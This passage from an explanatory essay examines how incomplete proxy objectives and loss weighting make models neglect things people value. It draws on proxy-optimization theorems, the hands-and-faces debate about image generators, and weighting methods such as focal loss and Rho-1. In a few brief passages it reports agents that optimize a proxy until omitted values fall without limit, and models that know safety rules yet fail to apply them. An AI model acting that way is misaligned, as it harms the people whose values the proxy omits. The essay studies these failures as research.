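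The second theorem gives two general conditions for unlimited loss, meaning that the agent eventually pushes true value down to or below any given level, however low. First, the set of achievable states at or above each level of value must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical way to meet this condition, because each additional unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses, and eventually almost none. Second, at least one attribute the proxy ignores must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions the result holds from any starting point and for any incomplete proxy, so choosing the proxy's attributes more cleverly doesn't prevent it.

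The theorem's assumptions may not hold in real situations. The theorem requires every attribute to compete with the others for resources, but some omitted attributes help the proxy. For example, a hospital that rewards only survival still has a reason to keep its instruments clean. The theorem also requires the agent to optimize without stopping, which no current system does, and the omitted attribute to have a weight of exactly zero.

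That last assumption matters a great deal. If the proxy in the example includes √c with a tenth of its proper weight, the agent stops at c = 0.06 and the true value is 5.13, not much better than leaving c out. With half the proper weight, the true value is 5.77, close to the maximum of 6. With logarithms, even a tenth of the proper weight keeps c at 0.57 and the true value at 2.93, whereas omitting c would let the true value fall without limit. So when people can't do without something, underweighting it is a different problem from omitting it. A reward model that gives factual errors too little weight is an example of underweighting, while a value-equivalent world model can omit something entirely.

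Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. One is for the agent to hold every ignored attribute constant. If the proxy matches people's values for the remaining attributes, any gain in it is then a real gain, but this requires knowing what to hold constant. The other is for people to keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. When a, b and c are at 3, 3 and 6, another unit of a or b adds about 0.29 and another unit of c about 0.20, so the proxy should contain a and b. At 5, 5 and 2, another unit of a or b adds about 0.22 and another unit of c about 0.35, so c should replace one of them. Updating the proxy guarantees progress only if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent them from changing its goal.

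### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) applies a similar argument to human values as a whole. Yudkowsky holds that a future shaped by goals that omit even one important part of human values could contain almost nothing of worth. The essay's main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the desire for novelty might find its single best experience and repeat it forever.

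In the budget example, the damage from leaving out a value depends on how the values combine. Adding the logarithms of a, b and c gives the logarithm of their product, so the last column of the table ranks outcomes as if value were a × b × c. If human values multiply in this way, losing one of them loses everything. If they add up like the square roots, losing c altogether lowers the total to 18% below the maximum. Boredom seems to multiply, since endless repetition would spoil almost any pleasure. Other values look more like additions; a world without chess, for example, would be a little poorer.

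John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason for optimism. The hypothesis is that many different learning systems will arrive at the same high-level concepts as people, because those concepts summarize the information useful for predicting distant parts of the world. If the things people care about are concepts of this kind, a capable model would learn them without anyone having to list them. A developer would then need only to point to a concept the model already had, rather than specify every part of it and risk leaving one out. But a given model may not learn a natural concept early, as the missing ball in Pong suggests.

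Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had already made part of the problem easier. GPT-4 could judge everyday moral situations much as people do, so developers had something close to a usable description of human values. Barnett thought Yudkowsky and others had expected this to be much harder to get. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently capable AI was always going to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them.

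Barnett and Yudkowsky agree that understanding a value is different from being motivated by it. In the budget example, an agent might know the full formula, √a + √b + √c, and recite it on request, but if its goal is √a + √b, it will still reduce c to zero. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that language models might likewise show a good understanding of safety rules when asked but fail to apply them during a task.

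Text prediction can teach a model what people value, since people write about it constantly. Later training determines whether the model acts on that knowledge. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as strengthening both a rewarded behaviour and the motivation behind it, while weakening other motivations the model might have acted on. On this account, a model could gradually lose its concern for a value that the reward omits, while still knowing just as much about that value.

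Training can also strengthen such concern. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios, and the model improved on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects in others. They suspect their synthetic training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. The gains extended to subjects the training had left out, which is some evidence against extreme fragility. A harder test would measure a value that neither the training scenarios nor the alignment tests were designed to cover.

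## Are these failures special to what people care about, or are they only noticed more?

We know about most of the failures described so far because someone noticed them. If people look more closely at hands than at hillsides, they may have missed just as many errors in hillsides.

### An argument about hands

Wei Dai compared hands with philosophy in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a forum post written when Stable Diffusion regularly drew hands with four or six fingers. Dai listed several possible causes. Hands take many poses, other objects often hide part of them, and most hands in the training images are tiny. They may also make up too little of the data for a model to use much of its capacity on them. Dai thought a mismatch between the loss and what people care about probably contributed too.

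John Wentworth replied that the hands might be no worse than the rest of the picture. His girlfriend, who practises drawing, had often said that an artist can fudge most things but not hands or faces, because viewers quickly notice anything odd in them. Dai's sample landscapes could therefore be just as wrong as the hands.

Dai answered that no human artist able to paint such landscapes would draw completely deformed hands. Wentworth agreed, but objected that this still measures quality by how good a picture looks to people. To see why the objection matters, suppose, for example, that viewers notice a tenth of the errors in landscapes and nine tenths of those in hands.

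| | Errors per 100 details, landscape | Errors per 100 details, hand | Noticed, landscape | Noticed, hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Human artist | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |

Even if a generator's errors were spread evenly, viewers would say that it paints better landscapes than the artist and worse hands, as Dai observed. The artist has learned from viewers where to take care, and the generator's loss doesn't contain that information. Dai's comparison is good evidence that artists and generators divide their effort differently, but it can't show that generators are worse at hands than at hills. A generator with an even error rate could still underweight hands if people lose more from a bad hand than from a bad hill.

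If viewers' sensitivity were the whole explanation, generated faces should look as bad as generated hands. Another commenter tried DALL-E 3 and thought they did. Gwern disagreed, arguing that faces are easy because the web is full of them and they nearly always have the same features in the same arrangement, while hands vary in many ways, including their orientation and how many fingers are visible. Gwern added that people spot faces very quickly but are forgiving about their realism, and often miss errors such as two left hands. With early face generators, the giveaway was usually an earring or the background. Gwern guessed that if DALL-E 3 really was bad at faces, OpenAI had probably filtered them out of the training data.

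The explanations make different predictions about how many errors a careful inspector would find.

| Explanation | Landscapes and buildings | Faces | Complicated things nobody cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice errors in hands and faces more | As many as in hands | As many as in hands | As many as in hands |
| Training specifically neglects what people care about | Few | Many | Few |
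| Variable things are hard to draw | Few where the content is simple | Few | Many |

Nobody in the exchange defended the middle row in that pure form. It is the strong claim, included here for comparison.

### Errors that viewers miss

Geometric checks can reveal errors without relying on what viewers happen to notice. In a correct perspective drawing, for example, the parallel edges of a building all point towards a single vanishing point. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) tested classifiers that used only geometric properties, such as lines or the relation between objects and their shadows, on generated images that had fooled simple automatic detectors. The classifiers reliably identified the generated images, although many of the scenes looked convincing. *Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes* (2023) suggests that people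 miss such errors because the brain often corrects them automatically.

Later generators still made perspective errors. *ControlVP* (2025) shows buildings whose parallel edges converge at different points, including one in a frame from the video generator Sora.

This is the best support for Wentworth's suspicion, though it doesn't show that landscapes are *as* wrong as hands. A classifier can recognise an image from a slight but consistent deviation, and there is no obvious unit for comparing a crooked roof line with a sixth finger.

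Experts also see errors that other viewers would miss. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) tested five image generators on 30 prompts for architectural styles, elements and building types, with four images per prompt. DALL-E 3 got all four images right for 40% of the prompts, the highest share of the five. Someone who can't tell an Ionic column from a Corinthian one would overlook many of the failures.

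*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) lets us roughly compare how often flaws occur with how often people mention them. More than 50,000 visitors to a website judged whether pictures, mostly of people, were real, and they had the option of explaining their answers. The researchers separately inspected the AI images that were harder to identify for flaws.

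| Type of flaw | Images with the flaw | Comments mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional, such as slack guitar strings | 58.7% | 21% |
| Anatomical, such as extra fingers | 51.4% | 61% |
| Stylistic, such as waxy skin | 39.0% | 30% |
| Physical, such as inconsistent shadows | 9.2% | 15% |

Anatomical flaws drew about 3.3 times as many comments as functional ones, relative to how often each occurred. Violations of physics drew even more by the same measure, so viewers don't only notice problems with bodies. The comparison is loose because the researchers inspected only images that fewer than 80% of viewers had identified, while the comments apparently also covered easier images, which probably had more obvious flaws in the hands.

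The study also varied how long people could look at each image. In one second, they identified 59% of the images with anatomical flaws and 55% of those with functional flaws. Unlimited time improved accuracy by 11% for anatomical flaws and 18% for functional ones. Functional flaws evidently take longer to find, often because they are away from the main subject.

### Faces against landscapes

If people are more sensitive to other people than to scenery, they should be better at spotting AI pictures of people. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman et al., 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgments from an online game at Microsoft. Players were right 62% of the time. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) gives the success rate as 65% for human faces and 59% for landscapes. Microsoft's detection program was right more than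 95% of the time and was about equally accurate in every category.

The landscapes therefore contained plenty of evidence of their origin that people overlooked. But a detector may use faint traces of the generating process that don't make a picture worse, so its success doesn't mean that the landscapes were badly drawn.

*Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* found no real difference between landscapes and portraits in how well its 161 participants could tell AI images from human-made ones. They recognised 66% of AI landscapes but only 54% of AI portraits, which seems to contradict the Microsoft result. But they were also readier to call any landscape AI-made, and wrongly did so for 32% of human-made landscapes, compared with 20% of human-made portraits. Averaging their accuracy on AI and human-made images gives 67% for both landscapes and portraits.

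Results for a single subject vary by far more than the six-point gap between faces and landscapes in Microsoft's game. People were right about portraits 54% of the time in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) and 85% of the time in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). In *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025), people recognised 63.7% of AI landscapes, buildings and interiors, but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev. Results depend so much on the choice of images that the six-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference between faces and landscapes.

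Telling AI pictures from real ones is also different from finding mistakes in them, because a portrait can look AI-generated even when every feature is in the right place. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalysed data in which 69% of people said they used a painting-like look as a clue and 65% said they used texture, but only 43% said they used the eyes.

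The evidence better supports Gwern's view that people are forgiving of faces. Players of Microsoft's game did worse than chance on faces from GANs, an old technology. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, people caught 73% of AI portraits and 77% of full-length figures, which have more complicated poses and less background blur. The body-part counts reported earlier also fit his view, since the best generators still drew many bad hands but hardly any bad faces. That is hard to reconcile with either people's greater sensitivity to flaws in what they care about or generators' neglect of it, since both should affect faces too. But the annotators who counted the flaws may have overlooked some bad faces themselves if people are as forgiving as Gwern thinks.

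### Important errors that look fine

An error that nobody notices does little harm in a picture meant only to be looked at, but it can still matter in a textbook. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, a review, describes a study in which DALL-E 3 drew 110 images of normal and malformed hearts. Experts judged 80.8% of them anatomically incorrect or fabricated. The review also cites plastic-surgery images from Midjourney that impressed expert reviewers visually but contained substantial anatomical errors.

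A student could easily learn the wrong anatomy from an inaccurate generated picture of a heart. People notice errors in hands more readily than errors in hillsides or hearts, so complaints overstate how much worse image generators are at hands than at hillsides, and understate how bad they are at hearts. Dai was mainly concerned with philosophy, where errors are harder to recognise than a sixth finger.

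### Neglect without concern

The strong claim predicts that lists of neglected content will consist mostly of things people value. But few people care about the bird feeders, DVD discs and blank space on documents that Bohacek and colleagues found generators suppressing. *Do I look like a `cat.n.01` to you?* (2025) asked image generators to illustrate entries from a hierarchy of concepts. The generators did poorly on abstract concepts and on uncommon, specific words. When given a narrow category, they tended to draw the broader one, without the narrow category's distinguishing features. One model, Kandinsky 3, drew monsters when given the names of rare animals.

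Except for the blank space, this fits the explanation that things are neglected because of their rarity and complexity. Viewers' attention can't explain it, since hardly anyone watches for errors in rare animals.

Being both small and important to people is evidently not enough to make a model drop a feature. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on how neural networks see, notes that diffusion models don't "accidentally forget" that faces have nostrils. Nostrils are small, and people would be appalled by a face without any. But nearly every face in the training data has two in the same place, so they are easy to learn.

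### Surprise and attention

Even if training never neglects something *because* people care about it, people might care most about the kinds of content that have a small loss share. One reason is that they take predictable things for granted and look for whatever could change their minds. Another is that they make signals small on purpose. A decimal point can be tiny because readers know to look for it, so its ratio of importance to size, wᵢ/pᵢ, is high by design. But people also photograph and write about what they care about, which tends to increase its loss share. Faces are common online for that reason.

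*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* reports that the time people spend on a word rises roughly in proportion to its surprisal, which is the same quantity as a language model's loss on that word, −ln p. So readers spend extra time on the words where a model's loss is highest, which seems to contradict the idea that people attend to what the loss neglects.

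Word frequency resolves the contradiction, because rare content can hold a reader's attention more strongly each time it appears and still contribute less to the average loss. Suppose a reader knows only how common each word is. A word that makes up a tenth of the text has a surprisal of ln 10, or 2.3, and one that makes up a thousandth has a surprisal of ln 1,000, or 6.9. The reader therefore spends three times as much extra time on the rare word whenever it appears. But each word's contribution to the average loss is p × (−ln p), which is 0.0069 for the rare word and 0.23 for the common one, about 33 times as much.

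*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes how surprisal has become a worse guide to reading times as language models have grown larger and more powerful. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) reviews possible reasons. One is that larger models predict rare words more accurately than people do. People spend more time on names, and less on function words such as "of", than these models' surprisal would predict. If a large model has a low loss on names, then, it has most likely learned them well rather than neglected them.

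*Correlates of Image Memorability in Vision Encoders* (Takmaz, Gatt and Dotlačil, 2025) compared how well people remember images with how well autoencoders reconstruct them. The memorability scores came from earlier participants, who had tried to recognise repeats among 10,000 photographs. Landscapes were the least memorable category, with an average score of 0.53, and food was the most memorable, with 0.80. The researchers trained small autoencoders on features that other networks had extracted from the photographs. People tended to remember images with higher reconstruction loss better, with a correlation of up to 0.58. For two large autoencoders that other researchers had trained to fill in masked parts of photographs, the correlation was below 0.08.

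The small autoencoders thus made their largest errors on memorable images, as one would expect if people attend to the varied and unusual. Takmaz and colleagues suggest that the link is so weak for the large autoencoders because, after so much training data, what surprises people is no longer unusual for the model. The two kinds of autoencoder also reconstruct different things, so training data may not be the only cause.

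Moderately surprising events tend to hold attention best. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* found that macaques tended to look away from events that were either very predictable or very unexpected, a pattern already known in people. In one analysis, part of the effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for other variables. A preference for moderate surprise would make sense for a learner, because it can't get better at predicting pure noise.

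Reading time, memory and gaze all measure salience, though, not importance.

### Patterns that people ignore

People also fail to use information that would help them. Changes too small for a person to see can make a network classify a photograph of a bird as a bicycle. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that explains some of these errors. They trained a new network entirely on images altered in this way and labelled with the first network's wrong answers, so the altered bird was labelled a bicycle.

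Every label in the training set looked wrong to a person, so a network that learned from the visible animals and objects should have failed on ordinary photographs. The trained network did well on them, so the patterns invisible to people must be real clues that networks use to tell what ordinary photographs show.

A test based on the features that networks use might show that people neglect highly predictive content. People rely on different features, presumably because human vision serves purposes other than labelling photographs. We should therefore expect people and models to pick up different things even where neither is performing badly.

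Training can reduce the mismatch. The essay also describes work by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained networks to resist small alterations to images and then searched for somewhat larger ones that still changed the networks' answers. These larger alterations also changed the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds. They measured at most 30 on a scale where two typical photographs differ by about 130. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

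### The missing experiment

A regression could separate the explanations. For each of several thousand concepts, a researcher would measure a generator's error eᵢ without asking viewers, for example by counting fingers or checking vanishing points. Dividing by the error of a model that omits the concept altogether would put fingers and roof lines on the same scale. The researcher would then fit

eᵢ = a + b₁·ln(frequency) + b₂·ln(size) + b₃·complexity + b₄·importance.

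People would have to rate importance before seeing any generated images, since a famous failure might seem important because it is famous. The ratings could follow the method of *Picture Changes During Blinks*, an old vision study by O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues. It altered scenes while observers blinked, and used descriptions from independent judges to decide beforehand which parts were of central or marginal interest. A separate group of viewers would report the errors they noticed in the generated images, and these reports would be a second outcome for the same regression.

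| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Importance goes with more measured error, even with the other variables included | The strong claim |
| Importance goes with more measured error, but only when the other variables are left out | The weak claim |
| Importance goes with more noticed error but not more measured error | People only notice these errors more |
| Importance goes with less measured error | Training favours what people care about, perhaps because they photograph it more |

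Complexity would be the hardest variable to measure, and measuring it poorly could produce false support for the strong claim. Suppose error depends only on complexity, complexity and importance have a correlation of 0.5, and half of the variance in the complexity scores is noise. In the regression, raising importance by one standard deviation would then appear to raise error by 0.29 standard deviations, although the true effect is zero. If b₄ is positive, researchers should therefore first look for some property of the content that the other variables missed.

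Nobody seems to have published this regression. Bohacek and colleagues came closest to its first term by relating each concept's mismatch to how often the concept occurs in real images. Their results are online, so someone could add importance ratings to them. However, their scores measure how strongly a concept appears in an image, so they would not detect that a hand has six fingers.

*ACVA-Bench* (2026) compared human ratings of how easy 150 abstract concepts are to picture mentally with how adequately six image generators depicted them. The correlation was only 0.215, so how easily people can picture a concept explains little of how well generators depict it. The study didn't measure how much a wrong picture would matter to anyone.

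## Does weighting training by human importance work?

If a loss counts fingers and grass by the number of pixels they cover, the obvious remedy is to change how it counts. Reweighting multiplies the error on each kind of content by a number mᵢ, so the training loss becomes

Σ mᵢ·pᵢ·lᵢ.

Setting each multiplier mᵢ to wᵢ/pᵢ, the ratio of importance to frequency, turns this sum into V, the measure of what people lose. Developers rarely know wᵢ, so in practice they base the multipliers on a designer's judgment, the model's own errors, a second model, or a record of where people look.

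### What a weight buys

The earlier example of reverse water-filling had four image components with variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, where the weakest was a small object that determined what the image meant. With 3 bits and no weights, the object got nothing. Multiplying its squared error by 16 affects the division of bits exactly as if its variance were 16 times larger, or 4 instead of 0.25. The bits now go to the three components whose weighted variance is at least 4, and the shared level θ satisfies

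½·log₂(16/θ) + ½·log₂(4/θ) + ½·log₂(4/θ) = 3,

which gives θ = 1.59. The object's own error is this level divided by its weight.

| Weight on the object | Bits for the object | Object's error | Error on each of the two largest components | Total error, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1.59 | 4.27 |
| 64 | 1.33 | 0.04 | 2.52 | 6.08 |

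Weighting the object by 16 cuts its error from 0.25 to 0.10 but raises the error on each of the two largest components from 1 to 1.59. The copy is 31% worse by the ordinary measure, but it is better for people if the object really is 16 times as important as its squared error indicates.

A weight of 4 or less has no effect, because the object is still below the threshold for receiving any bits. A developer who tried only doubling or tripling the weight would wrongly conclude that reweighting doesn't work. Above 4, each fourfold increase in the weight gives the object another two thirds of a bit.

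### Faces and objects

Gafni, Polyak and colleagues (2022) chose the weights themselves for *Make-A-Scene*, an image generator built at Meta. They complained that a loss covering the whole image did not match how much face pixels matter to people. Their generator produced the codes of a separate compression model, so they changed that model's training.

A segmentation network found the faces in each training image. A face-recognition network then processed each face twice, once from the original image and once from the compressed copy. The researchers summed the differences between the two sets of activations at five of the network's layers and added the total to the training loss. They later did the same for objects in general, using a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

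The generator also drew a map of the scene, with a label for each region. Eyes, noses and lips tended to vanish from the compressed maps because they covered so few pixels. Gafni and colleagues set higher weights for the parts of a face. They rejected the usual fix, a loss that favours rare classes, because it would also have promoted rare but less important things, such as fruit and toothbrushes. Few developers have distinguished importance from rarity so explicitly.

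Raters preferred pictures from the generator with the face losses to those from the generator without them 63.6% of the time for quality and 59.8% of the time for realism. FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), fell from 19.16 to 14.45. With the object loss, raters preferred the pictures in 62% of the comparisons for quality, but FID rose from 7.55 to 8.70. That version also had twice the resolution in each direction, so neither result is clearly due to the loss. The raters judged whole pictures, so their ratings don't show how much the faces improved or whether anything else got worse.

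The extra loss that Yue and colleagues used for text and faces is a cleaner test, since it kept many more words readable at nearly the same pixel error. In the four-component example, encoding the object more accurately makes the other components much less accurate, but that calculation assumes the code is already as efficient as possible. A real compression model may be less efficient, so it could improve the object with less harm to the rest.

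Gwern was surprised that developers of image generators didn't add similar losses for hands, since bad hands were probably the most common reason people rejected a picture.

### Hard examples

Setting weights by hand requires a list of what matters. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) bases the weights on the model's own errors instead. The paper's detector checked about 100,000 places in each image for objects, and nearly all contained only background. The loss on each background place was tiny, but their combined loss was much larger than the loss on the few places with an object.

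Focal loss multiplies the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln p, by a factor that shrinks as p, the model's probability for the right answer, rises:

−(1 − p)^γ · ln p.

With γ = 2, the loss at a location shrinks by a factor of 100 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and by a factor of 1,000 if the probability is about 97%. If the probability is 50% or lower, the loss shrinks by a factor of 4 at most.

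The table compares this with fixed weights for one network. The score is average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and accounts for both missed objects and false alarms.

| Training loss | Score |
|---|---|
| No weights | 30.2 |
| Objects weighted 3 to 1 over background | 31.1 |
| Objects weighted 999 to 1 over background | 25.1 |
| Focal loss with γ = 2 | 34.0 |

Rarity was evidently a poor guide to how much weight objects should get. Background examples outnumbered objects by about a thousand to one, but weighting objects enough to offset this made the detector worse than using no weights. With focal loss, the best additional weights favoured the background by 3 to 1, because focal loss had already reduced the weight of easy background examples.

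Difficulty isn't the same as importance either. In the invented language-model example from the first section, if every word had the average loss for its kind, focal loss with γ = 2 would raise the random serial numbers' share of the loss from 34% to 48%, but would raise the share of the drug-interaction warnings only from 0.3% to 0.4%. The serial numbers would keep their full weight throughout training because the model can never learn them. Focal loss suited the detector because most of its hard locations were hard for a reason that training could fix.

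### Useful tokens

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which tokens a language model can still learn. They first continued training a small model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked the loss on individual tokens. The loss fell notably on only 26% of tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

Their method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on a small collection of high-quality text. For mathematics, this was half a billion tokens, partly written by GPT models and partly selected by people.
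2. For each token in the much larger training set, subtract the reference model's loss from the current loss of the model in training. The result is the token's excess loss.
3. Train only on the tokens with the highest excess loss, 60% of them for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 70% for one with 7 billion.

Excess loss closely resembles the reducible loss that Mindermann and colleagues used to choose whole examples. It likewise screens out tokens the model has already learned and tokens that cannot be predicted.

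On nine sets of mathematical problems, the smaller model averaged 38.1% with selective training and 21.6% with ordinary training on the same web pages. The larger model averaged 66.2% with selective training and 55.8% without. The gap narrowed after the researchers trained all the models further on worked solutions and let them use programming tools. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger model then scored 51.8% with selective training and 48.4% without. The comparison somewhat favours selective training, because the ordinary models learned nothing from the curated half-billion tokens, even indirectly.

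People set the weights here by choosing the curated text, and the reference model applies their choice to billions of tokens they never read. This reinforces whatever priorities they had and can leave out important material they forgot. Suppose a model has a loss of 8 bits per word on warnings about drug interactions. A reference model trained on medical texts might have a loss of 3 bits, so the excess would be 5 bits and training would probably keep the warnings. A reference model trained on mathematics might also have a loss of 8 bits, so the excess would be 0 and training would skip the warnings as if they were noise.

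Several later methods change the source of the weights. *ssToken* (2025) says that reference models bring substantial gains, but that more practical and flexible ways to select tokens are needed. *DataFlex* (2026) describes one method that gives larger weights to examples with a higher loss. Another method it describes, ADAPT, weights each example by its similarity to a set of validation examples, so whoever assembles that set decides what counts as important.

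Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, try to identify the different strategies a model uses to solve a problem, such as proof by induction or by contradiction. The choice of strategy may depend on a single word, after which the rest of the answer is fairly predictable, so they give extra weight to tokens to which a fixed copy of the original model assigns low probability. If the first word of a ten-word answer has a surprisal of 3 bits and each of the others 0.1 bits, weights proportional to surprisal give the first word 77% of the total instead of 10%. Their loss mixes these weights with equal ones. On artificial tasks with known strategies, training with this loss recovered strategies that a standard loss missed.

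They suggest that controlling strategies could help reinforcement learning explore different approaches, but leave that to future work. Weighting by surprisal makes sense when surprising words mark real decisions. In ordinary text, surprising words may instead be names, typos or serial numbers, a problem that focal loss shares.

### Where people look

Eye tracking records what people attend to more directly. *ChartGaze* (2025) uses it to train models that answer questions about charts. One map shows how long people looked at each part of a chart, and a similar map, taken from the model's attention, shows which parts influence its answer. Training adds a penalty for differences between the two maps, with slightly more weight on the parts people looked at most.

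*Eyes on the Image* (2025) does something similar for chest X-rays. Its penalty compares the two maps in four ways, including their correlation and the distance between their centres. The method also multiplies each X-ray's penalty by a score for recording quality and by the square root of the number of times the viewer's eyes paused. If the recordings are equally good, an X-ray with 36 pauses therefore counts three times as much as one with 4.

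Both methods train the model to look where people look, whereas Make-A-Scene puts a weight on errors in the picture. This training helps only if the model also learns to interpret what it finds there. Despite its name, *GazeShift* (2026), which uses images of a headset wearer's eyes to estimate where they are looking, doesn't get its weights from people. It concentrates the reconstruction loss on the regions that its own attention picks out, much as some of the world models described earlier do.

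More seriously, gaze measures only salience. A doctor may recognize a dangerous condition at a glance and spend much longer on a harmless shadow, so weights based on the number of pauses would favour the shadow. A tumour the doctor overlooks gets no extra weight, although a model that caught it would be especially valuable. *GazeFusion* (2024) generates images designed to draw viewers' eyes to chosen places, and tested them by tracking the eyes of 20 people. If designers can direct attention this way, it isn't a reliable sign of what matters in an image.

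Weighting by attention may therefore produce outputs that withstand the inspection people usually give them. That is nearly all anyone wants from a picture on a greeting card. But in an anatomical drawing of a heart, the weighting could make errors harder to find, because the parts people check would be right. Reward models have the same weakness when raters overlook false statements.

### Weights that wear off

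Even a correct weight may have no lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting either animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly influenced how many pictures a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most weighted networks behaved like unweighted ones.

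On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test picture, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starts. The 82% figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement somewhat more likely. Results were similar for a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing.

The reason is that these networks could classify every training example correctly. The margin m of an example measures how far it lies on the right side of the boundary between the classes. Once m is large, the cross-entropy loss is approximately e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

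w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 256 is equivalent to reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. That matters a lot when margins are around 6. But a network that gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss by making all its margins larger, and a difference of 5.5 hardly matters when they are around 600. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a formal theory of how the effect of weighting fades.

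In the four-component example, weights matter because the model can't avoid every error, and the weights influence which errors remain. A network that can fit all its training data has no such trade-off. Consistent with this, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weights affect large models less than small ones. Weights remain useful in the case it studies, where developers retrain only a network's last layer and that layer has too few parameters to fit all the data.

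Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, also restored some of the importance weights' effect by keeping the margins from growing. They were uncomfortable with this remedy because the influence of the importance weights then depends on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with importance. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't help.

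*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to the shape of the loss instead of the size of the network. If the loss falls as 1/m instead of e^(−m), where m is the margin, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256. This matters however large the margins become. In the paper's experiments, a loss of this type beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy.

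Their theory also implies that the best weight can differ from the obvious one. In the case they analysed, where one class outnumbers the other in training but not in testing, the weight should be roughly the cube of the imbalance, or about 1,000 for an imbalance of 10 to 1. So a developer who knew exactly how important something was might still have to experiment to find the weight that makes a network treat it accordingly.

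Weights can also help by changing what a network learns early in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights make the network learn each distinction at the same speed but don't change the final result.

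How much the fading matters in practice depends on how long developers train. They normally train the language model in Byrd and Lipton's test for 3 or 4 passes through the data, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Developers also train large language models on text too varied for the models to fit perfectly, so some error always remains, and weights can shift it from more important tokens to less important ones. Weights on tokens therefore probably keep much of their effect in these models, which would be consistent with the gains from Rho-1.

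### Weights before or after training

The strongest evidence against weighted training comes from a case where the weights were right by definition. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, starts with the example of pneumonia diagnosis. A false alarm inconveniences a patient, but a missed case could be fatal. If a missed case is 99 times as bad, it seems natural to train a model with a loss that counts it 99 times as much.

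They compared this with a two-step alternative. A developer first trains the model without weights, so that it learns to give honest probabilities. If it gives class y a probability q_y and the class has weight w_y, the developer then replaces that probability with

w_y·q_y / Σ w_k·q_k,

where the sum runs over all the classes k. For pneumonia with a weight of 99, an honest probability of 5% becomes 84%. With only two possible diagnoses, the model would report pneumonia whenever the honest probability was above 1%.

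The researchers ran the comparison on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of several diseases or as disease-free. They repeated it on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where they gave the weight of 99 to the class that models find hardest. They trained each version five times. The table gives average results on test images by the *weighted* measures, which the weighted models were trained to optimize. Utility scores the final decisions, counting each correct answer according to its weight.

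| Class with weight 99 | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
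| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

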